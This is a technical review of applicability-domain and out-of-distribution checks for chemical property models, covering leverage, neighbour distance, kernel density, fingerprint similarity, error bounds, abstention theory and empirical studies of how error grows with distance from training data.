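The OECD guidance of 2007 illustrates the rule with a model of toxicity to the fathead minnow. The model has 86 training chemicals and one descriptor, log Kow, so the warning level is 3 × 2/86, or 0.07. Six training chemicals and two of the eight test chemicals exceed it.

In the six-point example, the warning level is 3 × 2/6, or 1. A new molecule's leverage exceeds this level only if the molecule lies below −3.1 or above 15.1, so molecules at 6 and 11.5 both pass. With so few training points, the rule allows extrapolation well beyond the data.

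Leverage also cannot be calculated when there are more descriptors than training molecules, because the matrix XᵀX then has no inverse. This would happen with 3,190 descriptors per molecule and a training set of a few hundred molecules. Modellers then have to select a few descriptors or use principal components.

A low leverage shows only that a molecule's descriptor values are typical of the training data. In the minnow model, any chemical with a typical log Kow has a low leverage, even if it contains a reactive group that none of the training chemicals had. A training chemical with high leverage can also distort the model, because it pulls the regression line towards itself. The model then appears to fit that chemical well, so searching the training set for large errors won't find it.

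### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Another approach is to measure how far a molecule is from individual training molecules. The usual distance between two molecules x and z is the Euclidean one, √Σ(xⱼ − zⱼ)². A monitor finds the k nearest training molecules, at distances d₁ to dₖ, and takes the average:

D(x) = (d₁ + … + dₖ)/k.

To set a cutoff, a group at the University of North Carolina in the study by Tetko and colleagues calculated the same average for every training molecule, using its k nearest neighbours among the others. If those averages have mean ȳ and standard deviation σ, the cutoff is

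D_T = ȳ + Zσ.

Z is usually 0.5, but Tetko and colleagues call it an arbitrary parameter. If the averages followed a bell curve, a Z of 0.5 would put about 31% of the training molecules outside the domain they define.

With k = 1, each of the six training points is 1 unit from its nearest neighbour, so the mean distance is 1, the standard deviation is 0, and the cutoff is 1. A molecule at 6 is 3 units from its nearest neighbour, so the monitor rejects it. A molecule at 11.5 is 0.5 units from its nearest neighbour, so the monitor accepts it. The range and the hull gave the opposite decision for both molecules.

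The result for the gap depends on k.

| k | Cutoff (Z = 0.5) | Mean distance at 6 | Mean distance at 11.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 3.33 | 1.50 |

With k = 2, the monitor still rejects 6, but it would also reject four of the six training points, each of which has a mean distance of 1.5. With k = 3, it accepts 6. Each cluster has only three points, so every training point's third neighbour is across the gap, and these long distances raise the cutoff. The Strasbourg group used k = 3 because it worked best for the group's nearest-neighbour model, but it may not be the best choice for detecting gaps.

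The distance also depends on the descriptors' units. Suppose two molecules have molecular weights of 150 and 180 and log Kow values of 1 and 4. The differences are 30 and 3, and the Euclidean distance is √(900 + 9), or 30.1. The second descriptor contributes almost nothing, although a difference of 3 on a logarithmic scale means a thousandfold difference in the ratio of a molecule's concentration in oil to its concentration in water. Dividing each descriptor by its standard deviation corrects this. Leverage needs no correction, because its formula already accounts for the spread of each descriptor.

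### Why leverage and neighbour distance disagree about the gap

Leverage is lowest in the middle of the gap because it measures how precisely the training data determine a straight line at each point. Measurement errors can shift or tilt the line. A tilt moves the ends more than the middle, so the prediction at 6 is more precise than the one at 11.5, even though no training molecule is near 6.

That conclusion depends on the relationship being linear. If toxicity rose to a sharp peak between 3 and 9, all six training points could still lie close to a line, and the prediction at 6 could be badly wrong. The leverage would still be 0.17, because the formula uses only the descriptor values, not the measured toxicities.

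The distance to the nearest neighbour does not depend on any assumed shape, so it is 3 at the centre of the gap whether the true relationship is a line or a peak. But a monitor using this distance would reject the molecule at 6 even if the relationship were a straight line, in which case the model's prediction there would be its most precise.

Leverage is therefore a reasonable measure when we have good reason to trust the linear form, for instance because chemists understand the mechanism. It is harder to justify for a neural network or a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), because the error formula does not apply to these models and their predictions need not follow a straight line across a gap in the training data.

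### Kernel density

Kernel density estimation measures how crowded the training data are around a new input. It places a small bell curve on each training point and averages the curves. With one descriptor, the density at x is

p(x) = (1/Nb) Σ φ((x − xᵢ)/b),

where φ is the standard bell curve and b, the bandwidth, sets the width of each curve. A low density means that the input is unlike the training data.

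With a bandwidth of 1, the density in the six-point example is 0.0015 at 6 and 0.083 at 11.5, about 55 times higher. This identifies 6 as the unfamiliar input, as the nearest-neighbour distance does. With a bandwidth of 5, the curves from the two clusters overlap in the gap, and the density is 0.058 at 6 and 0.044 at 11.5, so 11.5 is now the less familiar input. The result can therefore depend on which bandwidth someone chooses.

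The OECD guidance described density methods as the most advanced available in 2007, partly because they can identify empty regions inside the data. It also noted that they include less of chemical space in the domain than other methods do. Density methods are now used well beyond toxicology. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (Meng, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) used one to search for materials with an unusually high or low work function, the energy needed to remove an electron from a surface. The search relied on a random forest trained on 58,332 surfaces with calculated work functions. Meng and colleagues fitted a kernel density to these surfaces and turned it into a dissimilarity score by taking the negative logarithm. They kept only those of the more than 10 million candidate surfaces that scored 0.97 or less.

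Density becomes harder to estimate as the number of descriptors grows. Meng and colleagues described each surface with 15 numbers. Splitting the range of each number in half gives 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations. Their training set, though large for toxicology, averages fewer than two surfaces per combination. A density estimate can still work if the real data occupy only a small part of that space, as they often do.

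### Fingerprints, Tanimoto and cosine similarity

For molecules, a monitor can compare structures directly through their fingerprints. *Scikit-fingerprints* (Adamczyk and Staniszewski, 2026) describes a software library with more than 30 kinds of fingerprint. Some, such as MACCS, record which fragments from a fixed list a molecule contains. Others, such as the widely used extended-connectivity fingerprint (ECFP), need no list and assign each group of neighbouring atoms in the molecule to a position in a fixed-length string.

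The usual way to compare two fingerprints of ones and zeros is the Tanimoto coefficient. If one molecule has a ones, the other has b, and they share c, then

T = c / (a + b − c).

The denominator counts the fragments present in either molecule. For fingerprints with 40 and 50 ones, of which they share 30, T is 30/60, or 0.5. The coefficient runs from 0, for no shared fragments, to 1, for identical fingerprints, and 1 − T serves as a distance. (The 2007 guidance describes the denominator as the fragments in the training molecule alone. That would give 30/50, or 0.6, if the training molecule has 50 ones, but it is not the standard definition.)

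A difference in size between two molecules lowers the coefficient. If a small molecule's fingerprint has 10 ones and a large molecule's has the same 10 and 40 more, T is only 0.2, even though the large molecule contains every fragment of the small one.

Cosine similarity is less sensitive to size. For two lists of numbers x and z, it is

cos(x, z) = x·z / (‖x‖ ‖z‖),

where x·z is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For fingerprints of ones and zeros, this is c/√(ab). It gives 0.67 for the first pair of molecules and 0.45 for the second.

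Cosine similarity compares only the proportions of the entries. If three fragments occur 1, 2 and 1 times in one molecule and 2, 4 and 2 times in another, the molecules' cosine similarity is 1. A monitor that used only this score could not distinguish a short chain from one with twice as many of each fragment, although the alcohol and aldehyde examples show that chain length can matter.

To turn similarity into a domain, a monitor can require at least one training molecule within a chosen distance d₀. Liu and Wallqvist built this rule into a model of mutagenicity, which Luque Ruiz and Gómez-Nieto (2018) describe in *Study of the Applicability Domain of the QSAR Classification Models*. The prediction is a weighted average of the measured values yᵢ of all training molecules within d₀:

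ŷ = Σ yᵢ exp(−(dᵢ/s)²) / Σ exp(−(dᵢ/s)²).

Here dᵢ is the Tanimoto distance to training molecule i, and s controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose d₀ is 0.5, s is 0.3, and two training molecules are within d₀: a mutagenic one (y = 1) at a distance of 0.2 and a harmless one (y = 0) at 0.4. The prediction is 0.79, closer to the nearer molecule's value. If no training molecule is within d₀, the model gives no prediction. The developers have to tune both d₀ and s.

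The main weakness of these scores is that they depend on the fingerprint. Two molecules with a Tanimoto coefficient of 0.8 on one set of fragments may be dissimilar on another, so a cutoff is meaningful only for the fingerprint used to set it. Adamczyk and Staniszewski point out that nobody can know in advance which fingerprint is best for a task, but some choices solve specific problems. For example, ECFP can optionally record a molecule's handedness, which lets a monitor distinguish some stereoisomers that common descriptors cannot.

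A fixed fingerprint also gives the same similarity whatever property the model predicts. The 2007 guidance contrasts phenols with anilines. In fish, both cause the same kind of narcosis unless they carry more reactive groups, so one model can cover both. But aromatic amines, which include anilines, have considerable potential to cause mutations, while phenols do not.

Some programs check individual fragments instead of calculating an overall similarity, and warn the user if a molecule contains a fragment that is absent from the training set. This detects an unfamiliar group but can miss an unfamiliar arrangement of familiar ones. Simple esters cause only narcosis in aquatic organisms, as do simple hydrocarbon chains with a halogen atom attached. But a halogen next to the carbonyl group of an ester makes the molecule reactive and far more toxic. If the program's fragments are too small to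 span both groups, it will not warn the user about this combination.

### Which measures are wholly external

A distance is wholly external if the monitor calculates it from the training inputs using the monitor's own representation of them. Tanimoto similarity on a standard fingerprint is the clearest example. Neighbour distance, cosine similarity and kernel density also qualify if the monitor's builders choose the descriptors themselves.

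Many applicability domains use the same descriptors as the model. In the study by Tetko and colleagues, a group at the University of Insubria calculated leverage from the descriptors in its regression model. The North Carolina group built hundreds of nearest-neighbour models, each with its own selection of descriptors, measured the distance separately for each and averaged the results. Meng and colleagues fitted their density to the features their random forest used. A monitor can calculate all of these measures without the model's weights or internal probabilities, but the developer has to disclose which descriptors the model uses.

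The OECD guidance recommends this dependence, stating that every model should have its own domain, based on its descriptors and statistical method as well as its training chemicals. The monitor then ignores differences that have no effect on the prediction, but it cannot detect a relevant difference that the model's descriptors leave out, such as a new reactive group in the minnow model. A fingerprint would probably register the group, along with many irrelevant differences.

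Other distances require access to the model itself, so they are not external. One group in Tetko's study compared molecules by the predictions they received from the 100 individual neural networks in an ensemble. Two molecules counted as similar if their predictions rose and fell together across the networks.

Luque Ruiz and Gómez-Nieto propose a rivality index, which can be calculated without a model but requires the molecules' measured classes. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when a molecule is closer to molecules of the other class than to those of its own. In one dataset, a molecule had 23 neighbours of the other class closer than any of its own, and two learning algorithms repeatedly misclassified it. Developers can use the index to find where a labelled dataset is likely to cause trouble, but calculating it for a new molecule requires that molecule's class, which is what the model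 is supposed to predict.

Software now makes most of the external measures easy to apply. Adamczyk and Staniszewski's library implements eleven ways to define an applicability domain, including boxes, convex hulls, leverage, distance to the centre and distance to the nearest neighbours. The user fits a method to the training data, and the software reports whether each new molecule is inside the domain. Many of the methods also return a continuous score. The library builds on RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit that has no such functions.

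A monitor can also apply several checks in sequence. The 2007 guidance describes a four-stage procedure by Dimitrov and colleagues. The first three stages check whether a chemical's physical properties are within the training range, whether its structure resembles chemicals that the model predicted correctly, and whether it contains the reactive groups thought to cause the effect. The fourth assesses how likely the body is to convert it into something more active. The structural stage requires a record of the model's past results, and the last two require knowledge of toxicology, which a distance formula doesn't provide. Predictions are more reliable for chemicals that pass all four stages, but fewer chemicals pass all four than pass any single one.

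## Why distance should predict error, and where the argument breaks

The distance measures above can help catch errors only if errors tend to grow with distance. The usual argument that they do is based on smoothness. If neither the model's answer nor the true answer changes much over a short distance, a model that is accurate at a training point cannot be far wrong near that point.

### A ceiling on the error

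Let x be a new input, z the nearest training input and d the distance between them. Write f for the model's answer, y for the true answer and e for the size of the model's error at z. Suppose that f changes by at most L_f per unit of distance and y by at most L_y. (Mathematicians call these limits Lipschitz constants.) The error at x is the sum of three parts:

f(x) − y(x) = [f(x) − f(z)] + [f(z) − y(z)] + [y(z) − y(x)].

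The first part is no larger than L_f·d, the second has size e, and the third is no larger than L_y·d. Therefore

|f(x) − y(x)| ≤ e + (L_f + L_y)d.

With e = 0.1, L_f = 1 and L_y = 2, the error is at most 1.6 at a distance of 0.5 and at most 9.1 at a distance of 3. *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2024) derives a bound of this form and adds c to it when the recorded training answers may be off by up to c.

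The formula also gives a cutoff for d that isn't set by convention. The model's error is guaranteed to be within a tolerance δ if d is below (δ − e)/(L_f + L_y), which is 0.3 in this example for a tolerance of 1.

Beyond that cutoff, the model may be wrong, but the formula does not show that it is. At a distance of 3, the error could be anything from 0 to 9.1. The formula search that recovered sin(x² + y²) had almost no error even far from its data.

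The ceiling is often much too high because it allows for the model and the truth moving in opposite directions. If both rise by 2 per unit of distance, the ceiling rises by 4 per unit while the error stays the same. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020), which deals with learned models of how robots move, avoids this by bounding how fast the error itself changes. In its introductory example, the error changes by at most 0.19 per unit of distance, no point in the region is more than 0.36 from a training point, and the largest training error is 0.12. The error anywhere in the region is therefore at most 0.12 + 0.19 × 0.36, or about 0.19.

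The argument requires knowing these constants, which can't be determined from training inputs alone. Knuth and colleagues take extra measurements of the real system, find the steepest slopes among many pairs of points, and use a statistical model of extreme values to estimate an upper limit on the slope. They note that the method can fail when measurements are noisy, because two different results for the same input imply an infinite slope. This would be a serious problem in chemistry, where repeated toxicity tests often give different results.

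An upper bound on error can rank inputs usefully even if it is far too high. *DNNR* (2022) compared such bounds with the actual errors of two methods that predict from nearby training points. The bounds were about ten times the errors, but inputs with lower bounds tended to have smaller errors. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 on a synthetic dataset would have required around 10¹⁵ training points.

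A monitor with a record of training errors can lower the ceiling. The same argument works for any training point, so *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) uses the lowest ceiling from any of them. Suppose the model has an error of 2 at the nearest point, 0.5 away, and an error of 0.1 at another point, 0.8 away. With the same constants, the nearest point gives a ceiling of 3.5 and the other gives 2.5.

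### The linear case

The result for linear regression is stronger, because the expected size of the error does increase with distance. As the previous section explained, the error of a new prediction at leverage h has variance σ²(1 + h). The 1 comes from the scatter of the new measurement, and the h from uncertainty about the fitted line. Far from the data, h grows with the square of the distance from the centre, so the typical error grows roughly in proportion to the distance.

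This result assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the measurement errors are independent and have the same variance everywhere, and that the modeller chose the descriptors without looking at the measured values. Tetko and colleagues warn that the model itself deserves little trust at high leverage, so the formula is least reliable for the most distant molecules.

They also give the variance of the error on a training molecule, which is only σ²(1 − h) because the molecule pulls the fitted line toward itself. In the six-point example, the points at either end have a leverage of 0.42, so their training errors have variance 0.58σ². A new measurement at the same place would have an error variance of 1.42σ², which makes its typical error 56% larger. A monitor that relied on training errors would therefore underestimate the error most at the edges of the data.

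### When the truth jumps

If L_y is very large, the truth can change abruptly between two similar inputs. Chemists call this an activity cliff. Fan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the accuracy and generalizability of molecular property regression models*, looked for cliffs in lipophilicity, the preference for oil over water that log Kow measures. They selected pairs of molecules that had a fingerprint similarity above 0.75 but whose lipophilicity differed by more than 1 log unit (tenfold). If the similarity is a Tanimoto coefficient, the molecules in each pair are less than 0.25 apart, so L_y must be greater than 4.

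The researchers put one molecule from each pair in the training set and the other in the test set, which gave 290 test molecules. A neural network called GEM had a root-mean-square error of 0.674 log units on them. Its error was 0.660 on an ordinary test of the same property, in which the test molecules had different core structures from the training molecules. The comparison is rough because the two tests split the data differently, but having a close relative in the training set did not make these molecules any easier to predict.

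One would expect this of a model that favours smooth functions, as molecular models generally do, according to *When Molecular Similarity Works* (2026). Suppose a training molecule has a measured value of 2.0 and its near-twin has a true value of 3.5. A smooth model might predict 2.1 for the twin, an error of 1.4 despite the tiny distance between the two molecules. Newer models have not solved the problem. *Tabular foundation models for in-context prediction of molecular properties* (2026) compared errors on cliff molecules with errors on other molecules in 30 tasks. The difference was significant in 28 tasks for one recent model and in 26 for another, and errors were usually larger on the cliff molecules.

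A monitor that has the training answers can detect some cliffs. If two similar training molecules near the new one have very different measured values, L_y is large in that neighbourhood and the monitor should rate the prediction as less reliable. It can't detect the cliff this way if all the nearby training molecules are on one side and the new molecule is on the other.

Extra chemical knowledge reduces the error a little. Fan and colleagues gave GEM a set of rules about how lipophilicity usually changes when one fragment replaces another, and its error on the cliff molecules fell from 0.674 to 0.627.

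### When the model jumps, or fails to move

When L_f is large, the model's answer can change sharply where the correct answer does not. The best-known case is adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to make a network fail. The changed input can be very close to the training data, so a monitor that measures distance may not reject it.

Developers can limit L_f during training. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, do this by rescaling the weights in each layer. But a model can also respond too little. Suppose the truth changes by at least m per unit of distance from a training point and the model by at most L_f, which is smaller than m. The error at distance d is then at least

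(m − L_f)d − e.

With m = 2, L_f = 0.5 and e = 0.1, the error at a distance of 0.5 is at least 0.65, so distance does imply error in this case.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* that a monitor can miss such errors if it measures distance between the model's predictions instead of between its inputs. They trained a model to predict what a simulated vehicle would see next, given the current image and a steering command. The training drives included no collisions, so they contained many images near an obstacle but little variety in the steering there. The model learned to respond only weakly to steering near the obstacle, and its predictions for unfamiliar turns resembled those for recorded safe turns. A nearest-neighbour score on those predictions stayed below its alarm threshold on average, however far the steering departed from the recorded commands.

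That score uses the model's internal representation, so it is not external. An external monitor could compare the steering command with the commands recorded for similar images, and would be more likely to notice the difference.

### The distance depends on the representation

Two inputs can be close in one representation and far apart in another. *GraphCliff* (2025) compares how a fingerprint and two neural networks represent the same activity-cliff pairs. The GraphCliff network places molecules with the same overall structure close together, including some pairs whose activities differ sharply. The fingerprint preserves some fine distinctions that the network loses.

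The constants in the bound change with the representation too. If two molecules differ by 2 log units and are 0.4 apart, L_y must be at least 5. In a representation that puts them 0.05 apart, it must be at least 40. The steepness of a cliff therefore depends partly on the choice of representation. *The Geometry of Activity Cliffs* (2026) is about this dependence.

The argument fails completely if a representation gives the same description to two inputs with different true answers, as common descriptors do with stereoisomers. The distance between the inputs is then zero, so no finite L_y can account for the difference in their true answers. A monitor that applied the formula anyway would put the ceiling at e, however large that difference was.

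Using the model's own representation would not solve the problem. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) found that networks trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite pictures, tend to keep only the features that separate their training classes. In six of eight image collections, the network's 2,048 features varied in only about as many independent ways as there were classes. Distances measured with these features can miss an image of a completely different kind, because the network has discarded the information that would set it apart.

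DINOv2, a network trained on a wide variety of images, had the opposite weakness. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it wrongly accepted only 1.09% of images from other domains, but 81.21% of images of new classes from the same domain.

An external monitor has no access to the model's features, so it is likely to use those of a separate model such as DINOv2. It would probably detect a photograph of a dog sent to a tissue classifier, but it could easily miss a type of tissue that the classifier had never learned and would certainly get wrong.

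### Why distances lose contrast in high dimensions

Giving the monitor more descriptors makes it less likely to omit something important, but it also makes distances less informative. Suppose each input consists of K independent numbers, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The distance between two random inputs then behaves as follows:

| Numbers per input (K) | Average distance | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
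|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 48% |
| 15 | 1.56 | 0.24 | 16% |
| 100 | 4.08 | 0.24 | 6% |
| 3,190 | 23.06 | 0.24 | 1% |

The average distance grows roughly as √(K/6), but the standard deviation hardly changes. With 1,000 training inputs and K = 2, the nearest is typically about 0.016 away, compared with an average of 0.52. With K = 3,190, the number of values that ToxLens uses for a whole molecule, the nearest is about 22.3 away, only 3% closer than the average. The ceiling on the error would then be almost the same for every input and could not separate safe answers from doubtful ones.

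A single strange value also barely changes the distance. If one of the 3,190 descriptor values were 3.5, when no training value exceeds 1, the average distance would rise only from 23.06 to 23.25, less than one standard deviation. A simple range check on that descriptor would catch it.

Collecting more training data is a slow way to reduce distance. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) uses the result that the expected distance to the nearest of N training inputs shrinks as N^(−1/K), where K is the data's intrinsic dimension. Halving that distance takes 2ᴷ times as much data, which is 4 times for K = 2 and 32,768 times for K = 15.

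The problem is less severe for real molecules than in the table, because their descriptors are not independent. Its severity depends on the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways the data vary, which can be far smaller than the number of descriptors. Monitor builders can also use fewer descriptors, but they may leave out one that the task depends on.

### What learning theory proves about abstaining

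Some guarantees for abstention use neither distance nor smoothness. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) considers a binary classifier that learns from n labelled inputs drawn from a distribution P, then has to classify inputs from any other distribution Q. The paper assumes that the correct rule is the same for both distributions and belongs to a known class of rules, such as linear boundaries. The learner also receives n unlabelled inputs from Q before it decides what to reject.

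The Rejectron algorithm first fits a classifier to the training data, then searches the class for another rule that agrees with the classifier on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. It rejects every input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more such rules. If the classifier were still wrong on many accepted inputs, the true rule would be another such rule, so the search would not have stopped.

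Rejectron can reject an input near the training data and accept one far from it. Suppose inputs lie on a line, the positive ones form a single interval, and the training data contain positives at 4 and 6 and negatives at 2 and 8. Some rules that fit these points classify an input at 3 as positive and others classify it as negative, so Rejectron may reject it even though it is only 1 unit from the nearest training point. All of them classify an input at 100 as negative, so Rejectron accepts it even though it is 92 units from the nearest training point.

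The guarantee depends on the flexibility of the class, which its VC dimension v measures. With probability at least 1 − δ, at most a share 2ε* of inputs from Q are both accepted and wrong, and Rejectron rejects at most a share ε* of inputs from P, where

ε* = √(8v ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

A linear boundary on nine descriptors has v = 10. With 100,000 training inputs, 100,000 new inputs and δ = 0.05, ε* is about 0.10. The guarantee then allows up to 20% of new inputs to be accepted and answered wrongly, and up to 10% of familiar ones to be rejected. Halving ε* takes about four times as much data. When P and Q are the same, halving the standard error bound takes only about twice as much, because that bound shrinks roughly as v/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the slower rate in general.

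The 20% is a share of all new inputs, not of the accepted ones. A monitor that rejected 90% of inputs and was wrong about all the rest would still meet the 20% limit. The theorem also sets no fixed limit on the share of new inputs rejected. That share is at most the share rejected under P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If P and Q do not overlap, the monitor may reject everything.

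The learner needs the batch of new inputs because an adversary could find one input that the classifier gets wrong and submit it repeatedly. Each copy may look ordinary on its own, but a dense cluster of them is suspicious. Such clusters can also arise without an adversary, for example when a new disease produces many similar lung scans. A monitor that judges each input separately cannot offer this guarantee.

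Rejectron needs the training labels and the classifier's answers, but not its weights, so it could serve as an external monitor. A second version, URejectron, uses only the training inputs and the new inputs, without labels, and works with a classifier that someone else has trained, but it may reject more inputs than necessary.

The assumption about the class of rules is hard to satisfy in practice. For instance, nobody knows whether toxicity follows a linear boundary in nine descriptors. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee error and rejection rates much below √η. When η is 1%, that limit is around 10%, up to a constant factor.

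Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, reduce the amount of data needed by charging a fixed price α for each abstention. They count a wrong answer as a loss of 1 and prove that the expected loss is at most

α × (total variation distance) + 2v log₂(3n)/n.

With a penalty of 0.1, a total variation distance of 0.3 and the same v and n as before, this comes to 0.034. They also warn against rejecting every input whose label the training data don't determine, because this can reject everything even when nothing has changed.

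Both methods require a search for the best-fitting rule in the class, which can take far too long even for simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, make the problem easier by letting the learner reject the whole batch of new inputs. The learner must accept if the distribution has not changed, and whenever it accepts, its error on the new inputs must be low. They give efficient algorithms for several classes of rules. Some of these algorithms compare averages and higher moments of the new inputs with those of the training distribution.

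Rejecting a whole batch wastes many good answers, and the earlier tests could do so after a tiny change in the inputs. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) points out this problem and gives the first efficient algorithms that reject individual inputs. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extends these to more complicated rules. But the algorithms need training inputs that follow a mathematically convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction, and the chemicals that laboratories happened to test are unlikely to follow one.

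Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that without one, rejecting whole batches is essentially as hard as rejecting individual inputs. Even for linear boundaries, an efficient method would solve a long-standing problem widely believed to be intractable. They also show that the learner can get around this for linear boundaries by requesting the correct answers to inputs it chooses before it sees the new inputs. In toxicology, that would mean choosing extra molecules for a laboratory to test.

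## How well distance has predicted error in practice

The smoothness argument gives an upper limit on the error at each distance, but the actual error can be anywhere below it. To see how actual error changes with distance, researchers sort a model's predictions by distance from the training data and compare them with known answers. Chemists have done this for more than twenty years, and others have since tried it on materials, images, driving scenes and text.

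### Chemistry before 2025

Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues (2004), in *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator*, ran an early test on 20 collections of activity measurements from the drug company Merck. They repeatedly held back part of each collection, fitted a model to the rest and predicted the activity of the held-back molecules. They measured error as the root-mean-square difference between predicted and measured activity. Two of the measures they tried were useful for predicting error: a molecule's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the training set, and the number of training molecules whose similarity to it exceeded a chosen cutoff. Errors were smallest for molecules with very similar neighbours or very many neighbours.

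The result did not depend on the QSAR method or the descriptors, and the similarity score could use different descriptors from the model's. This is encouraging for external monitoring, because someone building a monitor may not know which descriptors the model uses.

The trend was weaker for diverse training sets than for narrow sets of closely related molecules. Sheridan and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find it in diverse sets at all. The trend seemed stronger where similar molecules tended to have similar activities. Anyone with the training data can check this in advance by seeing whether more similar pairs of training molecules have closer measured values.

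Sheridan returned to the effect of diversity in 2015, in *The Relative Importance of Domain Applicability Metrics for Estimating Prediction Errors*. He fitted a second model to predict the size of the first model's error from several candidate measures, then checked which measures it relied on. In earlier work on ten large, diverse data sets, the predicted activity and the spread of predictions within a random forest had supplied nearly all the useful information, out of seven measures tested. Similarity to the nearest training molecule had added almost nothing, but it became more important in less diverse sets, such as molecules from a single chemical series.

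The paper recommends including similarity when the average similarity between pairs of training molecules is 0.5 or more on the Dice index. For fingerprints of ones and zeros, this index is 2c/(a + b), where a and b are the number of ones in each fingerprint and c is the number they share. Two fingerprints with 40 and 50 ones and 30 in common therefore score 0.67, compared with 0.5 on the Tanimoto coefficient. The advice is less helpful for an external monitor of a model trained on diverse molecules, because the monitor can use the predicted activity but not the spread of predictions across the forest's trees.

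A score based on the nearest neighbour also leaves out every other training molecule. *General Approach to Estimate Error Bars for Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship Predictions* (Liu, Glover and colleagues, 2018) replaced it with a sum over the whole training set, in which molecules closer by Tanimoto distance count for more. This can change the ranking. With the weights from the mutagenicity model described earlier and s = 0.3, a molecule with one neighbour at a distance of 0.3 and all others beyond 0.9 gets a sum of about 0.37. A molecule with five neighbours at 0.35 gets 1.28, so the sum ranks it as closer to the training set even though its nearest neighbour is farther away.

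Liu and colleagues tested the sum on eight datasets, four of acute toxicity and four of other molecular properties. It correlated well with error in all eight, whichever learning method and descriptors they used. On the toxicity data, it correlated with error more strongly than the average distance to the k nearest neighbours did. A follow-up, *Molecular Similarity-Based Domain Applicability Metric Efficiently Identifies Out-of-Domain Compounds* (2018), found that the sum also identified large errors in predicted melting points. These included errors for molecules with almost no resemblance to the training set, which the spread of an ensemble's predictions did not identify.

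### Errors that cluster by region

Two molecules can be equally far from the training data and still have very different errors. Clark (2009), in *DPRESS*, allowed for this by giving each prediction its own error bar,

s = |e| + γd.

Here e is the model's error on the nearest training molecule, d is the distance to that molecule, scaled by the spread of the training set, and γ is how quickly error grows with distance from it. If e is 0.2, γ is 0.5 and d is 0.8, the error bar is 0.6. The formula has the same form as the ceiling in the previous section, but γ comes from observed errors instead of a guaranteed limit on the slope. To estimate γ, Clark left out each training molecule in turn, predicted it from the others, and divided its squared error among them, giving the closest molecules the largest shares.

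Clark trained models on 75 of 304 inhibitors of COX-2, an enzyme that anti-inflammatory drugs block, and tested them on the other 229. The error bar is meant to be a standard error, so about 68% of the real errors should be smaller than it. When Clark removed the distance term by setting γ to zero and used only the nearest molecule's error, far too many real errors exceeded the error bar. With the distance term and a diverse training set, the error bars matched the observed errors well, but were slightly too wide for the largest ones.

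The largest errors were more common in some regions of the data than in others, including regions that contained training molecules. They were not concentrated at the edges or among molecules with no close relatives. In this case, a cutoff on distance alone would have missed many of the worst predictions, but distance was useful when combined with a record of local errors.

Published applicability domains have the same problem. In five QSAR models, three for androgen receptor activity and two for membrane permeability, the predictions that the domain check wrongly marked as reliable came overwhelmingly from the groups of molecules on which the model erred most often.

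Some clustering of errors is inevitable if a check doesn't account for these groups. Suppose it accepts 1,000 predictions, of which 100 belong to a group with a 40% error rate and 900 to groups with a 5% error rate. The difficult group contains 40 of the 85 errors but only a tenth of the molecules. Rejecting the whole group would lower the error rate from 8.5% to 5%, but would also discard 60 correct predictions. A monitor can do this only if it has graded results for enough molecules in the group.

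### Toxicity and materials in 2026

The most recent toxicity results show a clear but uneven trend. Strømme and colleagues sorted the test molecules for ToxLens into four equal groups by their Tanimoto similarity to the closest training molecule. They averaged the results over 11 kinds of toxicity:

| | Least similar quarter | Most similar quarter |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for ranking toxic above harmless molecules | 0.77 | 0.86 |
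| Matthews correlation between predicted and true classes | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Calibration error | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The Matthews correlation is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's predicted probabilities and how often the predicted outcome occurs. All three measures were better near the training data, so the model's probabilities were least reliable for the molecules on which it made the most mistakes.

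The AUROC for binding to one part of the oestrogen receptor rose from 0.71 in the least similar quarter of molecules to 0.81, 0.95 and 0.96 in the other three. It changed only modestly for the Ames test and did not rise steadily for several other kinds of toxicity. Some quarters contained few toxic molecules, so part of this unevenness is probably noise. Strømme and colleagues treat the trend as an association across the whole panel, not as a rule about any single molecule. An AUROC of 0.77 is much better than guessing, so a monitor that rejected the whole least similar quarter would discard many useful predictions.

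The 2026 search for materials with extreme work functions used kernel density instead of similarity to a neighbour. Meng and colleagues divided the root-mean-square error of their random forest by the standard deviation of the work functions in the data, so always guessing the average would score 1. The error generally rose as density fell, and the forest's error bars also became less reliable. The researchers set the cutoff at a dissimilarity of 0.97, where the scaled error reached about 0.5, to keep only highly reliable predictions.

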